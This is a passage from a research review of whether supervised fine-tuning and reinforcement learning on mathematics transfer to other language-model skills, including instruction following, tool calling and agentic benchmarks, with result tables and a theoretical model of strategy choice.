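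Bad presentation could not lower scores on HeadQA and MC-TACO, because Cheng and colleagues compared the probabilities a model assigned to the possible answers instead of having it write a reply. After SFT, Qwen's score rose only from 36.1% to 36.4% on HeadQA but by 17 points on MC-TACO. Gemma lost 5 points on HeadQA and 9 on MC-TACO. These changes are smaller than the 44 and 45 points that the two models lost on IFEval, which suggests that SFT changed how the models reply but left much of their knowledge in place.

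One result points the other way. The long-solution SFT model from Huan and colleagues lost 29 points on MC-TACO, while the short-solution model lost fewer than 2. The researchers also noticed that their SFT model carried its mathematical habits into unrelated requests. When they asked it to write a resignation email, its reasoning was full of words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively".

For users, a change in how a model replies can be as bad as lost knowledge. A model that ignores the required format of an email has failed at the task, whatever it still knows. The distinction matters more to anyone who counts on the loss being permanent, because a short round of further training might restore a habit of replying much more easily than it could restore missing knowledge.

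The programming results are harder to interpret. SFT lowered scores on all three programming tests for both models in the repetition, and on LiveCodeBench in the original. The scores don't distinguish wrong programs from badly presented ones, so the size of the real loss is uncertain, but there is no sign that SFT on mathematics helped.

### Whether the comparison was fair

In both Qwen studies, the SFT and RL runs differed in more than method, most of all in the amount of training. In the repetition, each RL step used 16 attempts at each of 512 problems, for a total of about 1.6 million attempts over 200 steps. SFT made one and a half passes through 40,000 solutions, or about 60,000 examples.

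*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) tests whether RL's advantage over SFT in general reasoning comes from training on more attempts per problem. The RL model in that study made eight attempts per problem, while the ordinary SFT model saw one correct solution. The researchers first gave the SFT model as many correct solutions to each problem as the RL model had produced, 39,000 in total, which brought its general reasoning close to the RL model's. They then added about 98,000 incorrect attempts to match the RL model's total number of attempts, and the SFT model matched the RL model's general reasoning.

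Wrong solutions can help because a failed attempt can still show a useful approach. The researchers used a language model to label the method in each solution and found that larger sets contain more of the rarely used methods, which they credit for the better generalisation. The source of the solutions also mattered. According to *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, a carefully mixed set worked much better than solutions from a larger model alone, and combining this mixture with the matched quantity made SFT outperform RL. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) studies models that read images as well as text. It also attributes the gap to training data and proposes to narrow it by filtering the SFT examples.

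These results are the best evidence against a fixed rule that RL generalises and SFT does not. However, they concern reasoning performance, and the largest SFT losses in the two Qwen studies were in instruction following and everyday question answering. It is not clear that training on more mathematical solutions would reverse those losses.

#### Teacher and student

Cheng and colleagues suspect that SFT does more harm when the teacher differs from the student. Their solutions came from Qwen3-32B, which is more similar to Qwen3-14B than to Gemma, and SFT lowered Gemma's scores on all 14 tests outside mathematics but Qwen's on only ten. They explain this with a mathematical model of training in which RL strengthens every approach that leads the model to right answers, while SFT strengthens only the approaches that the teacher showed.

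The comparison does not isolate the teacher's effect, because Gemma had also received instruction training and its scores therefore had further to fall. The two models' IFEval scores fell by almost the same amount, even though only one had a teacher from its own family. A cleaner test would train Gemma on solutions from a larger Gemma model.

#### Learning rate and length of training

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the model's weights. Both Qwen studies used a rate 50 times higher for SFT than for RL, so SFT at a lower rate might have caused less forgetting, though perhaps the model would also have learned less mathematics. Chu and colleagues tried ten more SFT runs on the picture version of their card game, changing the learning rate and which parts of the model they trained, and none improved steadily as RL did. SFT struggled to learn the game in those runs, but they don't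 show whether a lower rate would prevent forgetting after SFT on mathematics.

Bai and colleagues argue that the size of the weight changes cannot explain the difference. By their measurements, SFT and RL each altered about 98% of the 14-billion-parameter model's weights, by nearly the same average amount. Such similar changes are hard to reconcile with the gap in learning rates over a similar number of passes through the data. The figures may instead reflect something all three files share, such as a different number format from the base model's, so they are weak evidence about how much each method changed the model.

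The runs also stopped at different points. In the repetition, Qwen gained 49 points on AIME 2024 from SFT and 19 from RL, so some of SFT's extra forgetting may come from its extra learning. This can't be the whole explanation, because the two methods produced nearly equal mathematics gains in the original study and SFT still did far more damage. When Cheng and colleagues extended their RL runs to 350 steps, mathematics scores followed the predicted curve, but coding and planning scores moved erratically. A longer RL run would therefore probably not transfer predictably.

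#### General data in the mixture

Developers seldom train on mathematics alone, but adding other subjects does not always protect an SFT model. Huan and colleagues trained the SFT version of General-Reasoner, from the audit of released models, on 232,000 examples from several subjects, and it still got worse at tasks that need little reasoning. All the solutions came from the same kind of teacher as before, so the extra subjects may have taught the model more facts and methods without giving it practice in brief, ordinary replies.

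### Using both methods

Mistral combined the two methods to train Magistral Small, the smaller of its two reasoning models. It applied SFT on reasoning written by the larger Magistral Medium, followed by RL. Overall, the combination scored better than SFT alone or RL alone. Mistral's data mixed mathematics and code, so the result is weak evidence about transfer from mathematics, but it suggests that SFT and RL need not be treated as alternatives. It is also consistent with the card-game experiments, in which RL worked only after an SFT stage.

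*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on what RL adds after SFT. It compares the SFT and finished Instruct versions of OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, at three sizes. The Instruct versions also went through later training stages, including RL with checked answers. The figures are the share of problems solved in one attempt on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

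| Parameters | GSM8K: SFT → Instruct | HumanEval: SFT → Instruct | MBPP: SFT → Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 17.8 → 74.3 | 42.0 → 40.6 | 28.3 → 27.1 |
| 13 billion | 64.9 → 81.0 | 44.8 → 45.3 | 35.3 → 37.4 |
| 32 billion | 75.6 → 87.6 | 53.4 → 54.3 | 39.8 → 38.1 |

The later stages raised mathematics scores by 12 to 57 points and changed programming scores by no more than about 2 points. With eight attempts per problem, the SFT versions solved more MBPP problems than the Instruct versions at two of the three model sizes, and more HumanEval problems at all but the smallest. Ye and colleagues conclude that RL helps most where the reward closely matches the reasoning the task needs, and that this match is weaker for programming.

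The 57-point gain at the smallest size may overstate the improvement in mathematical skill. The SFT version solved 17.8% of the GSM8K problems in one attempt and 69.1% in eight. If it had exactly the same chance on every problem, eight attempts would solve 79%. A model that lacks skill usually fails mostly on the hard problems, so failures spread this evenly suggest that the SFT version presented its answers unreliably. The models also differ in ways other than RL, and HumanEval and MBPP are the easy programming tests on which mathematics training showed the least benefit in other experiments. The result is still a useful check on the large programming gains that RL brings to raw pretrained models, because the models compared here had already learned to answer questions before RL began.

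### Forgetting less without generalising

The replication by Cheng and colleagues tests two models on the same 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, so the changes can be counted directly. A few extreme scores do not distort the median change across these benchmarks.

| Model and training | Tests that improved (of 14) | Median change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, SFT | 4 | −10 |
| Qwen, RL | 8 | +2 |
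| Gemma, SFT | 0 | −21 |
| Gemma, RL | 4 | −1 |

RL outperformed SFT in 26 of the 28 comparisons, but outperformed the untrained model in only 12. RL on mathematics usually causes less forgetting than SFT on a single teacher's solutions, but that does not mean it generalises. On these two models, the typical effect of RL outside mathematics was close to zero. Larger gains do occur, most consistently in contest programming, but they depend on the starting model and on how much mathematics it learns during training.

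## Experiments that test mathematics-trained models as agents

Nearly all the tests so far score a single reply from the model, but in an agentic task one early mistake can spoil everything after it. People who say that training on mathematics makes better agents may mean that the model writes better plans, uses tools better, or finishes more long tasks. A model can improve in one of these ways without improving in the others.

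The evidence on written planning questions is mixed. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, RL on mathematics raised Qwen's score on ACPBench but lowered Gemma's. ACPBench also doesn't test whether a model notices when its surroundings differ from what it expected, such as when a drawer that should hold a pillow is empty.

### In a simulated house and shop

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, ran the cleanest test of whether mathematics training helps a model complete interactive tasks. They mainly studied training on games, but for comparison they trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics alone, using 100 RL updates with eight attempts at each of 64 problems per update. They then tested this copy, with no training on interactive tasks, on following instructions in ALFWorld, the simulated house, and buying products in WebShop, the simulated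 shopping site.

Two other copies had the same mathematics training plus practice at Sudoku, Minesweeper and Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In the games, one copy earned a reward only for winning, while the other was scored on each move. A solver program found the best moves in each position, and this second copy got +1 for choosing one of them, 0 for any other legal move and −1 for an illegal or unreadable one.

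| Training | ALFWorld, tasks completed (%) | WebShop, partial credit (%) | WebShop, full success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 8.3 | 0.9 |
| Mathematics | 11.6 | 21.8 | 0.5 |
| Mathematics and games, reward for winning | 11.0 | 32.8 | 0.6 |
| Mathematics and games, reward for each move | 16.1 | 42.0 | 1.3 |

The mathematics-trained copy completed about 16 of the 134 ALFWorld tasks, up from about two before training. In WebShop, it earned more partial credit by buying products that matched more of each request. It fully satisfied only about two of the 500 requests, compared with about five before training, but that drop is too small to be meaningful. Full success stayed near zero for every copy, so the gain in partial credit shows progress towards correct purchases but hardly any increase in their number.

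Much of the gain may again come from learning to answer in the expected form. The same mathematics training raised the model's score on GPQA Diamond from 7.0% to 35.5%. Guessing would yield 25%, so before training the model was evidently failing to give readable answers to multiple-choice questions. ALFWorld requires a readable command at every turn, so a model with that fault would fail almost every task there too, however well it understood the tasks.

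Yuan and colleagues did not train a copy on another non-interactive subject, such as chat, so their results can't separate the effect of mathematics from the effect of RL. In the Riverside experiments, chat training improved programming scores about as much as mathematics training did, and the same could be true here. Each row of the table also comes from a single training run, although the researchers repeated the tests.

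Training on games helped further, especially when the model earned a reward for each move. The mathematics-only copy gained 70% as much as the copy rewarded for each move on ALFWorld, and 40% as much in WebShop's partial credit. When the model was rewarded only for winning, the games added 11 points of partial credit in WebShop and nothing on ALFWorld. The copies that practised games also had the full mathematics training, so some of their lead may come from having more training overall.

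### Using a tool learned on mathematics problems

A developer can also give a model tools during mathematical training. In *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Qwen2.5 using only mathematics problems, but let the model write a Python program, read its output and continue reasoning. (This team, mainly at the Chinese company Meituan, is not the Nvidia team that built AceReason-Nemotron.) The model could do this up to five times per problem at first, and later up to ten. It earned +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one, and between −1 and +1 for the form of its tool calls. The researchers call the method Tool Generalization Reinforcement Learning (TGRL).

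They then tested the model, with its Python tool, on GPQA, TheoremQA (whose questions require applying a theorem), and held-out questions from WebInstruct, which covers mathematics, physics, biology, business and philosophy. These are the results for the 32-billion-parameter model.

| Model | GPQA (%) | TheoremQA (%) | WebInstruct (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B without the tool | 38.6 | 48.2 | 68.5 | 1.6 |
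| Qwen2.5-32B with the tool | 35.1 | 42.8 | 61.9 | 5.0 |
| With the tool, after RL on mathematics | 46.4 | 57.4 | 82.3 | 56.7 |

Giving the untrained model a Python tool lowered its scores on all three general tests. After RL on mathematics, the model with the tool scored 8 to 14 points higher than the original model without it. In one chemistry example, the model uses a few lines of code to calculate the pressures of gases at equilibrium. Two other methods that train models to use code on mathematics problems also raised GPQA scores for models of this size, to 42.3% and 43.5%, so the gain does not depend on the details of TGRL.

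The size of the gain is less certain. The Meituan team lists the instruction-trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 at 51.9% on MATH-500, but Li and colleagues measured 69.0%, so the starting scores may be too low. The team also did not report results for a copy trained on the same mathematics without the tool. Ordinary reasoning could therefore account for part of the improvement, as it did on GPQA in several experiments without tools.

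The full gain depended on the reward scheme as well as the mathematics problems. When the researchers removed the scheme that scored the answer and the tool calls separately, the 32-billion-parameter model's WebInstruct score fell from 82.3% to 68.9%, and its AIME 2025 score fell by a similar amount.

TGRL shows that a model that has learned to use one tool on mathematics problems can also use it on other exam questions. It does not show that the model can do an agentic job, because each question still has one short answer, and running a program to calculate something does not change the problem the model has to solve.

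### Calling tools the model has not seen

An agent usually has to work with functions it did not practise on. *MENTOR* (Choi, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested whether small Qwen models could do this after training to solve mathematics problems with tools that run Python code. The problems came from the set that Nvidia's researchers built for AceReason-Nemotron. The test was BFCL-v4, a function-calling benchmark in which a model must call the right function with the right inputs.

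The researchers compared three main ways to train on the same mathematics. In SFT, the model imitated tool-using solutions by Qwen3-235B, a much larger model. In outcome-only RL, it earned a reward only for the right answer. The researchers' own method, MENTOR, adds two rewards to outcome-only RL, one for using the same set of tools as the larger model, in any order, and one for making no failed tool calls.

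| Model | Before training (%) | SFT (%) | Outcome-only RL (%) | MENTOR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.0 | 24.6 | 25.1 | 25.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.4 | 26.5 | 32.9 | 33.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29.8 | 30.1 | 30.7 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4 | 42.2 | 42.8 | 43.4 |

All three kinds of training raised every model's score, but only Qwen2.5-7B gained much. It improved on every part of the benchmark. Outcome-only RL raised its score from 3.9% to 14.1% on conversations that require several calls in a row, and by 8 to 10 points on the two parts where it had already scored above 60%. On the part the benchmark's designers label agentic, no small model scored above 12% after any training, and the large model that wrote the solutions scored only 19%.

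The gains for the other three models are no larger than the differences between experiments. In a separate comparison of reward schemes, Choi and colleagues report scores for Qwen2.5-7B about two points lower than those in the table, for both outcome-only RL and MENTOR. The retrieval results are somewhat stronger. On three sets of questions that required looking up information, outcome-only RL raised the average score by 1.7 to 5.9 points, depending on the model.

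SFT on mathematics did no damage in MENTOR, although it had almost destroyed tool use in Cheng and colleagues' experiment. The training solutions probably explain much of the difference. Those in MENTOR contained working tool calls, so the models kept practising tool use, whereas Cheng's models imitated long pieces of written reasoning.

RL on mathematics without tools has had no consistent effect on function calling. In Cheng's experiment it lowered Qwen's score and raised Gemma's. *Magistral* reports that a much larger model, Magistral Medium, scored 87.4% on Mistral's internal function-calling test after RL on mathematics and code, compared with 87.2% before.

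### Inventing tools, and thinking instead of acting

Reasoning training could also make a model a worse agent. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on tasks that required tools, and saved a copy of the model every 100 steps. It then tested each copy on requests for which the model had no tools or only irrelevant ones, so the right response was to make no call. As the model's reward on its training tasks rose, it made far more tool calls on these requests.

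This run trained on tool use directly, so it can't show whether RL on mathematics has the same effect. In MENTOR, small models rewarded only for right answers developed the opposite habit, using their tools less and less as training went on. Small models can often solve a problem without a tool, and a failed call can lead them to a wrong answer. Adding the reward for calls that run without error cut failed calls almost to zero. Whether a model overuses or neglects tools seems to depend more on how the developer sets the reward than on whether the problems are mathematical.

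A related worry is that a model trained to reason at length will keep thinking when it should try something. *The Danger of Overthinking* (2025) describes a trade-off between acting to get feedback and working out in advance what would probably happen. It reports that reasoning models consistently relied on their own simulations and neglected signals from the environment.

Practice on mathematics could encourage this. A contest problem contains everything needed to solve it, so there is no outside information to gather and longer thought is usually worthwhile. But the observation concerns reasoning models from early 2025 that had mixed training, so it does not isolate the effect of mathematics. Mathematics training also need not have this effect when it includes a tool. In one of TGRL's runs, which started from a pretrained model, the average number of exchanges with the Python tool rose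 from 1.6 to 4 per problem.

### Training on agentic tasks instead

The small gains from mathematics should be compared with the gains from training on agentic tasks, which is what a developer who wants a better agent would normally do. That training also has limited transfer. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that models trained by RL in one environment cope well with harder or easier tasks there, but transfer less well to unseen environments. The weaker transfer was related to changes in background knowledge and in the form of the model's inputs and available actions. The study's 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning version, *Does Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, describes the transfer as unstable. Training in several environments one after another worked better, with gains in the later ones and little forgetting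 of the earlier ones.

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) at Meta measured the losses in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a short warm-up so that it had some ability in every environment, then ran RL in one environment at a time for 150 steps. They used ALFWorld, WebShop, Sokoban and SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory. Each figure is the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three runs.

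| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (after warm-up) | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

Training in an environment raised success there by 20 to 61 points and lowered success in every other environment. Even between ALFWorld and SciWorld, which involve similar manipulation of objects, training in one did not improve success in the other. WebShop success after training in ALFWorld is 30.5% in this table and 17.8% in another table in the paper, but both figures are below the starting score. In another set of runs with a different warm-up, Sokoban scores rose very slightly after training in other environments, while the other scores fell.

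The losses were smallest after training in SciWorld and Sokoban, where the model has to read a lot of text at each step and plan far ahead. To test the effect of more text, the researchers added irrelevant details to the training observations, such as the colour of a wall. This raised average success in the other environments by 6% to 43% in relative terms. Letting the model think step by step during training also helped preserve its success in unseen environments, even where it did not improve results in the training environment. This is some evidence that long reasoning is not itself the cause of poor behaviour as an agent.

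The models' starting points were too different to conclude from these losses and the gain in ALFWorld that mathematics training prepares a model better for housework than for shopping. Before RL, Yuan's pretrained model completed 1.3% of the ALFWorld tasks, so its score could hardly fall, while the Meta team's model already completed 21.9%. Mathematics training raised Yuan's model to about half of the Meta team's starting level.

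Yuan and colleagues also saw losses when they trained an agent that already worked. They trained Qwen3-8B on airline and shop tasks from τ²-bench, in which a model handles customers' requests by talking to a simulated user and calling a company's tools. GRPO with a reward for the final result raised success on held-out airline tasks from 26.1% to 34.8%, but success on telecoms tasks, which the model had never seen, fell from 20.2% to 13.5%. When the model instead earned a reward for each action that matched a stronger model's choice, the airline score rose to 46.4% and the telecoms score rose slightly, to 22.5%.

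### Transfer between coding benchmarks in a very large model

The clearest success in agentic transfer comes from a much larger model. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters that uses 32 billion at a time, on only 1,700 tasks. The model had to make a requested change to a real software project in 1,000 of them and produce a specified result at a command line in the other 700. The reward was the share of hidden checks that the finished work passed, or zero if the model broke a feature that had worked before.

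After roughly one pass over these tasks, the researchers tested the model on six outside benchmarks, four of which appeared after they had collected their training data.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Tasks | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | resolve issues in real software projects | 731 | 60.1 | 64.8 |
| DeepSWE | add new features to real projects | 113 | 31.0 | 43.4 |
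| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | hard command-line work | 89 | 67.4 | 82.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | harder and longer command-line work | 74 | 1.4 | 12.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | a revised version of the same tasks | 66 | 0.0 | 7.6 |
| SWE-Marathon | build complete systems over many hours | 20 | 5.0 | 25.0 |

Scores rose on every benchmark, and the combined improvement is far larger than chance would produce. The individual gains on SWE-Marathon and SWE-Bench Pro are not statistically significant, and the SWE-Marathon gain is only four tasks out of 20, from a single run. The researchers work for Surge AI, which built the training tasks, so they have an interest in a good result.

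Mehta and colleagues compared attempts at the same task before and after training to find out what the model had learned. Before training, the model usually did most of the work even when it failed, and its median failed attempt on DeepSWE passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. In one case, it built nearly everything in a list of 20 requirements but failed because it put two functions in the wrong place. After training, it more often completed every requirement, tested its work against the request and kept existing features working. It also took fewer steps, with the median on DeepSWE falling from 150 to 98. The researchers concluded that the model had learned how to finish work, because it already had most of the knowledge it needed.

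Contest mathematics problems give a model less practice at keeping track of many requirements. Each problem usually has one question and one answer, so a model cannot do 19 parts properly and forget the twentieth. Mathematics training may still teach careful checking, but that is a narrower habit than keeping track of a long list of requirements while changing someone else's software.

The Kimi result shows transfer between kinds of programming task, since the training and the tests both consist of software work. Mehta and colleagues cite their own earlier work, which found transfer between less similar tasks. Training a model on long office tasks, none of which involved software engineering, raised its SWE-Bench Pro score from 20.5% to 26.3%. This 5.8-point gain is modest, but larger than the 4.7 points that the coding tasks added for Kimi, which started from a much higher score.

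### From terminal work back to mathematics

*ReTerm* (Xie, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured transfer in the opposite direction. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B to recover from its own mistakes at a command line. They collected its failed attempts and had a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, continue from the point of failure. Qwen3.5-9B first learned to imitate about 6,000 of these rescues, then trained with RL on 4,000 further tasks, sometimes starting from the broken state that one of its own earlier attempts had left.

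The model's success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 20.2% to 34.8%. It also improved at mathematics, from 76.7% to 86.7% on AIME 2024 (three more correct answers out of 30) and from 73.3% to 93.3% on AIME 2025 (six more out of 30). It gained 11.0 points on a test of spreadsheet work and 3.1 points on Aider Polyglot.

The AIME gains are large for training that was not about mathematics, but their cause is unclear. The first stage was SFT on text from a stronger model, which may have passed on better reasoning along with command-line skills. Xie and colleagues compare the stages of training only on Terminal-Bench, so it is unknown how much of the AIME gain came from RL. The only test set-up they describe gives the model a command line. If they used it for AIME too, the model could have written programs to search for answers, and its new command-line skills would have helped directly. With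 30 questions a year and apparently one attempt at each, luck could also account for a few of the extra correct answers.

Even so, the result fits the experiments in which training on games, puzzles and chat raised mathematics scores. It also complicates the idea that mathematics is the foundation of agentic ability, because here the agentic training came second and mathematics performance improved.

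### The missing test at frontier scale

None of these experiments trains a frontier-scale model on mathematics alone and then tests it on long agentic work. The mathematics-only models have 32 billion parameters or fewer, and the one tested on ALFWorld and WebShop has 4 billion. The trillion-parameter Kimi model was tested on tasks that take hours, but its training consisted of software work.

The small models' results are a poor guide to what the missing experiment would show. A model that fully satisfies fewer than 1% of shopping requests is too weak for the test to detect a moderate gain or loss in its ability to finish a job. Strong models, by contrast, often fail after getting most of a long task right. If mathematics training makes each step a little more reliable, the benefit should grow with the length of the task. For example, if a task requires 50 steps and the model cannot repair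 its errors, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes 36% of such tasks, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 61%. But if strong agents fail mainly because they misread feedback or lose track of requirements, practice on self-contained problems may not help them.

A good experiment would start from an instruction-trained model that already completes a fair share of tasks on a benchmark such as Terminal-Bench. One copy would receive RL on mathematics without tools, and another would receive the same amount of RL on other material, such as chat or science questions. If only the mathematics copy improved at command-line tasks, the gain would be hard to attribute to answer format or to RL in general. If both improved equally, a developer could not prevent the gain just by choosing different problems.

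## Explanations of why training on mathematics transfers or fails to

The same training on mathematics can help one model and harm another, so any explanation has to cover both effects. Cheng and colleagues give the most complete explanation, using a simplified mathematical model of how a language model picks a method. Other researchers have measured how far training moves a model from its starting point, or traced the gains to longer answers.

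### Choosing a strategy and carrying it out

Cheng and colleagues divide a solution into two stages. The model picks a strategy, such as working through cases, and then carries it out to reach an answer. If $z$ is the strategy and $y$ the answer to a problem $x$, the probability of the whole solution is

$$\pi(z, y \mid x) = \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid x, z)$$

A model can fail because it picked a strategy that doesn't work on the problem, or because it made a mistake while using a good one.

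In this simplified model, every problem has a fixed list of numbers, called its features, and every strategy has a list of weights. Multiplying the two lists together gives each strategy a score, and the scores determine the probabilities. All problems share the same weights, so a change that RL makes while training on a mathematics problem also changes the scores on any other problem with similar features. The overlap between a new problem $x'$ and a training problem $x_i$ measures how much of the change carries over:

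$$c(x', x_i) = \frac{\langle \phi(x'), \phi(x_i) \rangle}{\lVert \phi(x_i) \rVert^2}$$

where $\phi$ stands for the features. With an overlap of 1 the change carries over in full, and with an overlap of 0 it doesn't carry over at all. Adding up a strategy's overlaps, but only for the training problems that the strategy can solve, gives its total support on the new problem.

The main theorem describes where RL ends up after very long training with a very weak penalty for drifting from the base model. On a new problem, the model uses only the set $\mathcal{S}$ of strategies with the most support, and divides its choices among them in the same proportions as the base model did:

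$$\pi_{\text{RL}}(z \mid x') = \frac{\pi_0(z \mid x')}{\pi_0(\mathcal{S} \mid x')} \quad \text{for } z \text{ in } \mathcal{S}, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the base model. The proportions stay the same because every strategy that reaches the right answer earns the same reward. Only the drift penalty affects how the model divides its choices among those strategies, and it favors staying close to the base model.

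In SFT, by contrast, each written solution shows one strategy, and training raises the probability of that strategy at the expense of all the others, including some that would also have worked. After training, the model uses only the demonstrated strategies with the most support. Their relative proportions also differ from the base model's, because SFT makes the largest updates on solutions to which the model had assigned low probability.

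### An example with three strategies

Suppose a base model facing a new task chooses case analysis with probability 0.3, recall of a known fact with probability 0.5, and enumeration of every possibility with probability 0.2. Case analysis and enumeration solve the mathematics problems used in training equally often, and recall does not solve them. After RL, the model stops using recall and chooses between the other two in the same 3 to 2 ratio as before. The last column of the table shows what happens if the model instead imitates a teacher that always uses case analysis.

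| Strategy | Base model | After RL | After SFT on case analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case analysis | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Recall | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Enumeration | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |

If the model carries out every strategy perfectly, its probability of choosing a strategy is also its success rate on tasks that only that strategy can solve. RL on mathematics then raises the success rate from 0.3 to 0.6 on tasks where only case analysis works, but lowers it from 0.5 to 0 where only recall works and from 0.8 to 0.6 where either works. A base model with different initial preferences would gain and lose different amounts.

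SFT does better than RL on tasks that need case analysis and worse on tasks that need enumeration. Under the theory, SFT can therefore transfer better than RL when the teacher's strategy suits the new task, and Qwen's GPQA Diamond score did rise more after SFT than after RL.

Real training stops long before the end point, and the theory also covers that case. If training multiplies the odds of choosing a rewarded strategy by some factor on a training problem, it multiplies the odds on a new task by that factor raised to the power of the overlap. Suppose RL has raised the total share of the two rewarded strategies from 0.5 to 0.9 on the mathematics problems, which multiplies the odds by 9. On a new task with an overlap of 0.5, the odds multiply by the square root of 9, or 3, and the share rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Success then rises from 0.3 to 0.45 on a task that needs case analysis and falls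 from 0.5 to 0.25 on one that needs recall.

The end point depends on an exact tie between enumeration and case analysis. If enumeration solved slightly fewer training problems, the finished model would drop it too, even though RL had often rewarded it. Cheng and colleagues point out that without the drift penalty, the model collapses onto whichever working strategy it preferred at the start, which here would be case analysis alone. Huan and colleagues set the penalty to zero, so the theorem's claim about preserved proportions doesn't strictly apply to their runs.

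### What the theory assumes

Cheng and colleagues assume that training never changes a problem's features, meaning the model's internal description of the problem, and changes only how the model chooses a response. They also assume that all tasks share a fixed library of strategies and that the training problems do not overlap, though they say the result extends to a weaker condition than no overlap.

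The second stage, which turns strategy choices into success rates, also relies on the assumption that mathematics training does not change how well the model carries out each strategy on a new task. This excludes one of the most likely forms of transfer, the more careful working that Liu and colleagues saw in programming answers after RL.

The theory is also easier to fit to results than to test. Nobody can read a real model's strategy library, and Cheng and colleagues did not estimate the overlaps between mathematics problems and their 14 other benchmarks. They say the mix of gains and losses matches the theory's qualitative predictions, but some choice of overlaps and initial preferences could produce almost any mix. A stronger test would estimate overlap from a model's internal states before training and then predict which benchmark scores will improve.

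### Counting strategies in real solutions

Cheng and colleagues tested whether RL changes which strategies a model uses. They had Qwen3-14B answer 240 questions in mathematics, programming and science, 16 times each before RL on mathematics and 16 times each after. A language model described the main strategy in each answer, which the researchers call its route, without judging whether the answer was right. It then grouped answers that shared a route, without knowing which were written before RL and which after, and a second language model checked the labels.

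The average number of routes per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL, with the largest drops in programming. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval for the change: −0.78 to −0.38). One programming task was to find the smallest difference between two numbers that are at least a given number of positions apart in a list. Before RL, eight answers kept a sorted list and used binary search, six compared every pair, and two sorted the positions by value. After RL, all 16 used the sorted list.

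RL also brought out new approaches. Of the 3,840 answers after training, 487 (12.7%) used one that was absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. For example, on a question about finding two patterns near each other in a text, all 16 base answers compared positions pair by pair, while 11 of the trained model's answers used a faster search.

These routes may not be new to the model. A strategy that the base model uses 2% of the time has a 72% chance of not appearing in 16 answers. A second set of 16 answers from the base model would also contain some routes missing from the first, so without that comparison it is unclear how much of the 12.7% comes from training.

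Other losses hardly look like a change of reasoning strategy. In one tool-use test, the prompt asks for five facts about axolotls, and the base model correctly makes a single call to a function that returns them. After RL on mathematics, the model makes the same call, then invents further turns of the conversation and repeats the call, so the grader marks it wrong. The trained model no longer stops when it should, and mathematics training may not have rewarded stopping. In another case, the trained model accepts a false claim about which of two magazines is older, although the text it was given includes a date that the base model used correctly. Its answer is in the right format, so at least some errors after training are real mistakes rather than formatting failures. Each case is a single example and shows only that such failures occur.

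### How far training moves the model

Huan and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer produces from the text. They ran the same questions through the base model and the trained model. At each layer they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to reduce the hidden states to two coordinates. They averaged these coordinates over the questions and layers to get one central point per model, then measured the distance between the two points. The table shows the average distances for their models trained on the same mathematics.

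| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on short solutions | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 |
| SFT on long solutions | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 |
| RL | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 |

RL changed the model least in every group. The paper concludes that RL transfers better than SFT because it preserves the model's internal structure, while SFT disturbs it.

The non-reasoning column does not support the second half of that conclusion. RL and SFT on long solutions moved the model almost equally far on non-reasoning tasks, yet the SFT model did far worse on them. The released models fit that claim even less well. The next table shows the distance and the Transferability Index for non-reasoning tasks, where a negative index means that the model got worse.

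| Model | Method | Distance | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | RL | 1.1 | −6.8 |
| SimpleRL-14B | RL | 2.7 | 76.6 |
| S1.1-32B | SFT | 7.5 | −36.8 |
| General-Reasoner-14B | RL | 64.8 | 38.9 |
| S1.1-7B | SFT | 205.7 | −166.3 |
| OpenThinker2-7B | SFT | 5486.2 | −34.6 |

General-Reasoner moved almost nine times as far as S1.1-32B and improved, while S1.1-32B got worse. DAPO-Qwen-32B hardly moved but got much worse at following instructions. Distances in different base models may also not be comparable, which is another reason not to conclude much from them.

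The second measurement compares the models' outputs with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the measure behind GRPO's drift penalty. For two sets of next-token probabilities, $P$ and $Q$, it is

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \log \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

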